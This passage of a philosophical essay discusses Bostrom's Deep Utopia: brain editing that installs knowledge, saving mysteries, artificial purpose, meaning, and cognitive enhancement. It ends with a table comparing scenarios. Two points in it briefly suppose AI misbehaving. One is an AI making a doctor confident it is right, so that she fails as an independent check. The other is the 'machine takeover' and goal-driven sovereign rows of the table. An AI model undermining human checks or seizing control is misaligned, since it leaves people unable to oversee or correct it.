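A device might have to alter millions, billions or even trillions of synapses. At 1,000 a second, it would need 12 days to alter a billion and 32 years to alter a trillion, about five times as long as a medical degree takes. To alter a trillion in an eight-hour night, it would have to alter about 35 million a second.

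The second and third steps may be even harder. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that transferring large amounts of information from one brain to another was probably infeasible, because each brain stores it in its own way, probably as patterns across many neurons. Copying a pharmacologist's synapses into a patient's brain might be as useless as copying the index of one book into another. The machine would have to translate the pharmacologist's knowledge into the patient's format, which Bostrom told Bi was a task for mature superintelligence.

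Bostrom thinks reading, thinking and talking will remain the best ways to change what is in your brain until a technology can change it directly. Bi sensibly concluded that learning might outlast people's production of new work. An AI could write a better book than *Deep Utopia*, but Bi would still have to read it. Learning would therefore become deeply redundant only once that technology arrived, which might be long after machines had overtaken people at research.

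If the editing worked, people could have knowledge, understanding and ability on request. A doctor who forgot how to find adenomas could quickly have the skill restored. But people who needed to understand the world to catch a machine's errors would be worse protected than before, because an AI that can give a doctor knowledge this way can also make her confident that the AI is right. She might explain the drug very well and still be useless as an independent check on the AI.

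### Saving some mysteries for later

On his website, Bostrom introduces *Deep Utopia* by asking what a greyhound that has caught the mechanical lure would do with it. Researchers could be in the same position once all the worthwhile science is complete. In the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, anything left might require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. People could still contemplate the truths machines had discovered and enjoy their elegance.

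Bostrom thinks the supply of profound truths that people can grasp might be limited, whereas a cup of tea may be as good on your 200th birthday as it was a century earlier. A person's own discoveries also become less dramatic with age. He doubts that his lectures can interest his students as much as a toy xylophone did when they turned one, although they now understand much more. Even if people stopped developing, he doesn't think life would have to be tedious. He compares such a life to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns within fixed rules.

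How long the important truths would last depends on how fast a person learns them. Suppose there are a thousand that could change how someone sees the world. At one a month, they would last 83 years, about a lifetime now. Someone who expected to live for 100,000 years could learn only one a century without running out.

Bostrom suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might therefore spread the mysteries out. "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity," he said, and people might save some of it for a special occasion, like champagne from a rare year.

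This idea is attractive but ambiguous. People might stop machines from solving a problem at all, so that whoever solved it later would be the first to know the answer. Or machines might solve it without revealing the answer. The later solver could then still have the surprise and the understanding, but she would be finding an answer that machines had already found, like the man in Suits's utopia who would rather not be told.

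Only some mysteries are suitable to set aside for humans to solve, and the cause of a fatal disease isn't one of them. The best candidates are the timeless problems that Bostrom once advised today's thinkers to leave to their successors. The two pieces of advice fit together well, although his earlier advice makes human discovery look less valuable and the later advice is meant to preserve it.

A singleton could protect a shared mystery. Among competing powers, one company could spoil it for everybody by announcing the answer. Individuals would find it easier to protect their own ignorance, as football fans do when they record a match and avoid the news. In deep utopia, someone who heard the answer by accident could have the memory erased and start again. She would really be working the answer out the second time, but the task would be somewhat artificial because she had created the need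 for it by erasing what she knew.

### Artificial purpose

Even people who don't need to do anything can take up a task for the sake of having one, or let an AI design one that suits them. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. Games are the obvious example, but winning a game usually doesn't affect anyone who isn't involved, and some people want to make a difference.

One way to arrange this is for someone else to need you to succeed. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a person who could pledge to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest. In mathematics, Ann might pledge to be miserable unless Ben proves a theorem unaided. Ben's proof would then help Ann in a way that no machine's proof could. The reviewer finds such schemes a little gimmicky, and that seems right, because Ann could have avoided needing the proof by not making the pledge. The need would be more natural if a community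 already cared about human proofs, as football fans care about the World Cup.

Relationships are more promising. Bostrom told Bi that they are one of the more plausible sources of purpose in such a world, because part of what people value is the connection with a particular person. A father who wants to explain the phases of the moon to his daughter himself has to understand them. A machine could explain them better, but then she wouldn't be learning from him. Brain editing could spare him the studying, but he would still need to know the subject. Bostrom's religious and ancestral examples are similar. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a perfect record of her life in a data centre wouldn't fulfil that wish.

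These purposes give people a strong reason to keep some knowledge, but little reason to keep most of it. For example, they give a family a reason to know its own history and a parent a reason to know what children ask about, but they don't give anybody much reason to know about water treatment.

The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive in deep utopia. If a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift after two years of training, the contest might lose its excitement. Such predictions seem less of a threat to inquiry. If a machine told a woman that she would understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in fourteen months, she would still have the whole proof to learn.

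The reviewer liked only one part of *Deep Utopia* without reservation, its brief mention of zones where utopia doesn't apply. In such a zone, a climber who fell into a crevasse could really die, and doctors without an AI would need to know medicine. Discovery would matter again because people would suffer without it. But the reviewer asks what should happen when the dying climber changes his mind. The question is harder for medicine, because a parent could hardly refuse a sick child an existing cure just because finding one would be more meaningful.

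### Loving the good without producing it

Some philosophers would say that artificial purposes can't make a life meaningful. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton describes it, a crucial ingredient of a meaningful life is orienting oneself towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts were entirely redundant couldn't do that. Bostrom replies that they could still be virtuous and love and appreciate the good around them, and would have better opportunities to do so than people have now. He asks why this shouldn't be enough. He also offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", on which a life can be meaningful without producing anything good.

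A defender of Metz might say that someone who loves justice but never helps anybody doesn't love justice very much. That criticism is fair where people need help, but nobody would need it in a solved world, so it would be strange to accuse the utopians of neglecting anyone. A separate objection is that they might still miss being needed.

Bostrom's reply gives understanding a role that machines can't take over. People can't appreciate a proof unless they can follow some of it, though they can be grateful for a drug without knowing how it works. If loving what is good is part of a good life, people need to understand some of what is good. They don't need to have discovered it or be able to discover more, although some practice at discovery may help them appreciate it, just as people who play the piano badly often hear more in a concert than people who don't play. Bostrom also thinks that some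 quieter values, such as beauty and keeping up traditions, could become more prominent once urgent needs no longer take priority over them. Pure curiosity may well be one of these values.

Hammerton enjoyed the book but expects many readers to find life after the end of all useful effort a low priority at present. Bostrom answers in his opening pages that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that extreme cases can act as a "philosophical particle accelerator" that separates our values into their elements. But Hammerton complains that Bostrom never returns to these points and that the book has no proper conclusion. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes another disappointed reviewer, who says that after a long build-up Bostrom leaves the question unanswered and runs out of time on page 427.

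More seriously, Hammerton objects that Bostrom suggests pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning without saying how to weigh them against meaning, and that he doesn't defend his theory of meaning systematically against its rivals. The first omission is a problem for anyone who cares about knowledge. Suppose a utopian can choose between a blissful life in which machines install everything she knows and a slightly less pleasant one in which she works some of it out. Bostrom describes the attractions of both very well but gives her no way to decide. Hammerton allows that Bostrom may not have intended to go so far into the theory of value.

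The particle accelerator example is still useful because deep utopia removes nearly every practical use of knowledge, which the comparison between the two oracle-owners was also meant to do. But people's judgements about such a strange world may be unreliable.

### Would a raised mind be the same knower?

People in deep utopia might also become superintelligent. If they kept up with the machines, they would no longer have to ask what their knowledge was worth beside a much greater mind. Those who still had biological brains might not keep up. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast.

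Qualia Computing's *“Letter from Utopia” and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media* reprints a fictional letter by Bostrom in which an enhanced being writes to a present-day human. The writer hopes to be "a coming phase of you", as the full moon is a later phase of the crescent. Growing up is a good precedent for this. A four-year-old who becomes a chemistry professor keeps few of her beliefs and hardly any of her interests, yet we still consider her the same person.

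The precedent is weaker for sudden changes. If a machine replaced all of a woman's beliefs and interests in one night, it might be more accurate to say it had replaced her. Bostrom says in the Cognitive Revolution interview that if people are taken too far from their present projects, they may also lose themselves. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees. On that view, she might be largely the same knower after one enhancement and only slightly the same after fifty, with no exact point at which she stopped being the same knower.

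The answer also depends on the kind of enhancement. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the outside world would seem very slow to a mind that was merely faster. A woman who thought a thousand times faster would presumably have much the same thoughts as before, only sooner. She would be the same knower, though perhaps a lonely one, since a five-minute chat with a friend would seem to take three and a half days. A mind of higher quality would have thoughts she could never have had, and might have almost no interest in her old questions.

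Some people will suspect that being so clever would spoil the pleasure of finding things out. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for such suspicions in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Anyone who thinks more intelligence would be bad should ask whether less would be good. If they think less would also be bad, they need to explain why people already have the right amount. The test puts the burden of explanation on the sceptic, but it doesn't prove that enhancement would be good. The sceptic could perhaps reply that people have built their lives around their current abilities.

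Holding beliefs that a machine installed would not be much of an achievement, even if they fit with everything else the person believed. In *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, Carter and Pritchard describe a man called Chip who has a computer chip in his brain without knowing it. Whenever he wonders which way he is facing, he forms a correct belief but has no idea why. Most philosophers would deny that he has knowledge. A second man has an equally reliable implant that fits in with the rest of what he believes, and he is clearly better off. Installed beliefs about the drug could be like either man's, but in both cases nearly all the credit would belong to whoever made the implant.

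Installed abilities are different. In another example, genetic enhancement makes a man named Lestrade much better at seeing how facts explain one another. The police give him ten facts about a murder and three suspects, and he quickly works out who did it. Carter and Pritchard consider his understanding his own achievement because he succeeded by using his ability. They think enhancement should aim at achievements of this kind, not just more knowledge.

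A machine could therefore install the ability to discover drugs, and a woman who then discovered one would deserve credit. But the machine couldn't make it true that she had already discovered one. If it gave her a vivid memory of three years in the laboratory, the memory would be false.

Michael Sandel objects that as enhancement contributes more to an achievement, our admiration moves from the player to "his pharmacist". Winning a computer game means little if a cheat code has removed all the obstacles. Carter and Pritchard answer with the example of a mathematician who takes modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, and solves a problem she would otherwise have been too tired to finish. Her success still came mostly from her skill, an unskilled person on the same drug would not have solved the problem, and she will probably go on to harder ones.

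This is convincing about modafinil, which keeps someone awake but adds no mathematical ability, and less so about an enhancement that supplies nearly all of someone's mathematical ability. An enhanced person can also move on to harder problems only while some remain, and Bostrom worries that the supply of truths is limited. Carter and Pritchard could also answer that great skill can take the place of an obstacle, as Pritchard's account of achievement allows for a champion's effortless tennis shot. On that view, a superintelligent woman who found a cure in an afternoon could be proud of it. Bradford would disagree, since she thinks achievements have to be difficult.

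They also draw on the theory that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Suppose a surgeon wears smart glasses that let her watch a patient's vital signs without looking away. If the glasses are closely enough integrated with her thinking, what she achieves with them is her own achievement. But counting a superintelligence as part of her mind in the same way doesn't increase her contribution to a cure if the machine would have found it just as quickly without her.

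### The five parts compared

The table gives the most likely position of ordinary people in each scenario.

| Scenario | The cure | Knowing that it works | Understanding why | Having worked it out | Keeping the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine takeover | Survivors get it if the machine allows | Survivors might know | Survivors can study | Possible, with little effect | Possible, but gives no control |
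| One dominant power | It decides who is treated | It decides who is told | It can support or prevent study | It can leave problems for people | It can afford to pay for training |
| Many competing powers | Available to those who can pay | Usually easy to find out | At people's own expense | People are seldom first | Little paid reason to train |
| Tool | People make it with the tool's help | People test it themselves | People need it to use the tool well | People share the credit | Needed every day |
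| Oracle | People follow its recipe | It tells them | They can ask and study | The oracle did it | Needs deliberate practice |
| Genie | It supplies the cure on command | Patients notice that they are better | Optional, if the command was safe | The genie did it | Helps people choose commands |
| Sovereign | It may act before anyone asks | Depends on its goals | Depends on its goals | It did, unless it left the problem alone | Depends on its goals |
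| Shallow redundancy | Machines supply it | People can ask or study | People have to study | A pastime | Needs practice |
| Deep redundancy | Disease may no longer exist | A machine can install it | A machine can install it | Only for people who choose to do without help | A machine can install or restore it |

The rows overlap. A single dominant power could be a sovereign, for example, and deep redundancy could occur under either. The scenarios also depend on large assumptions. The takeover scenario assumes that a great advantage in intelligence brings a great advantage in power, which Timothy B. Lee doubts. *Deep Utopia* assumes that people have solved the problems in *Superintelligence* and share the benefits reasonably well. Its account of learning also assumes that brain editing is possible, but even a superintelligence that could cure every disease might find no safe way to do the third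 of Bostrom's four steps.

None of the scenarios is a forecast. Bostrom wrote on his website in 2026 that the birth of superintelligence was presumably not very far off, but that is a view about timing, not about which scenario people will live in. The scenarios also can't settle what is worth having. They suggest that people in deep utopia could come to understand the drug without studying, but two people could agree about every entry in the table and still disagree about whether understanding is good in itself or only for producing cures.
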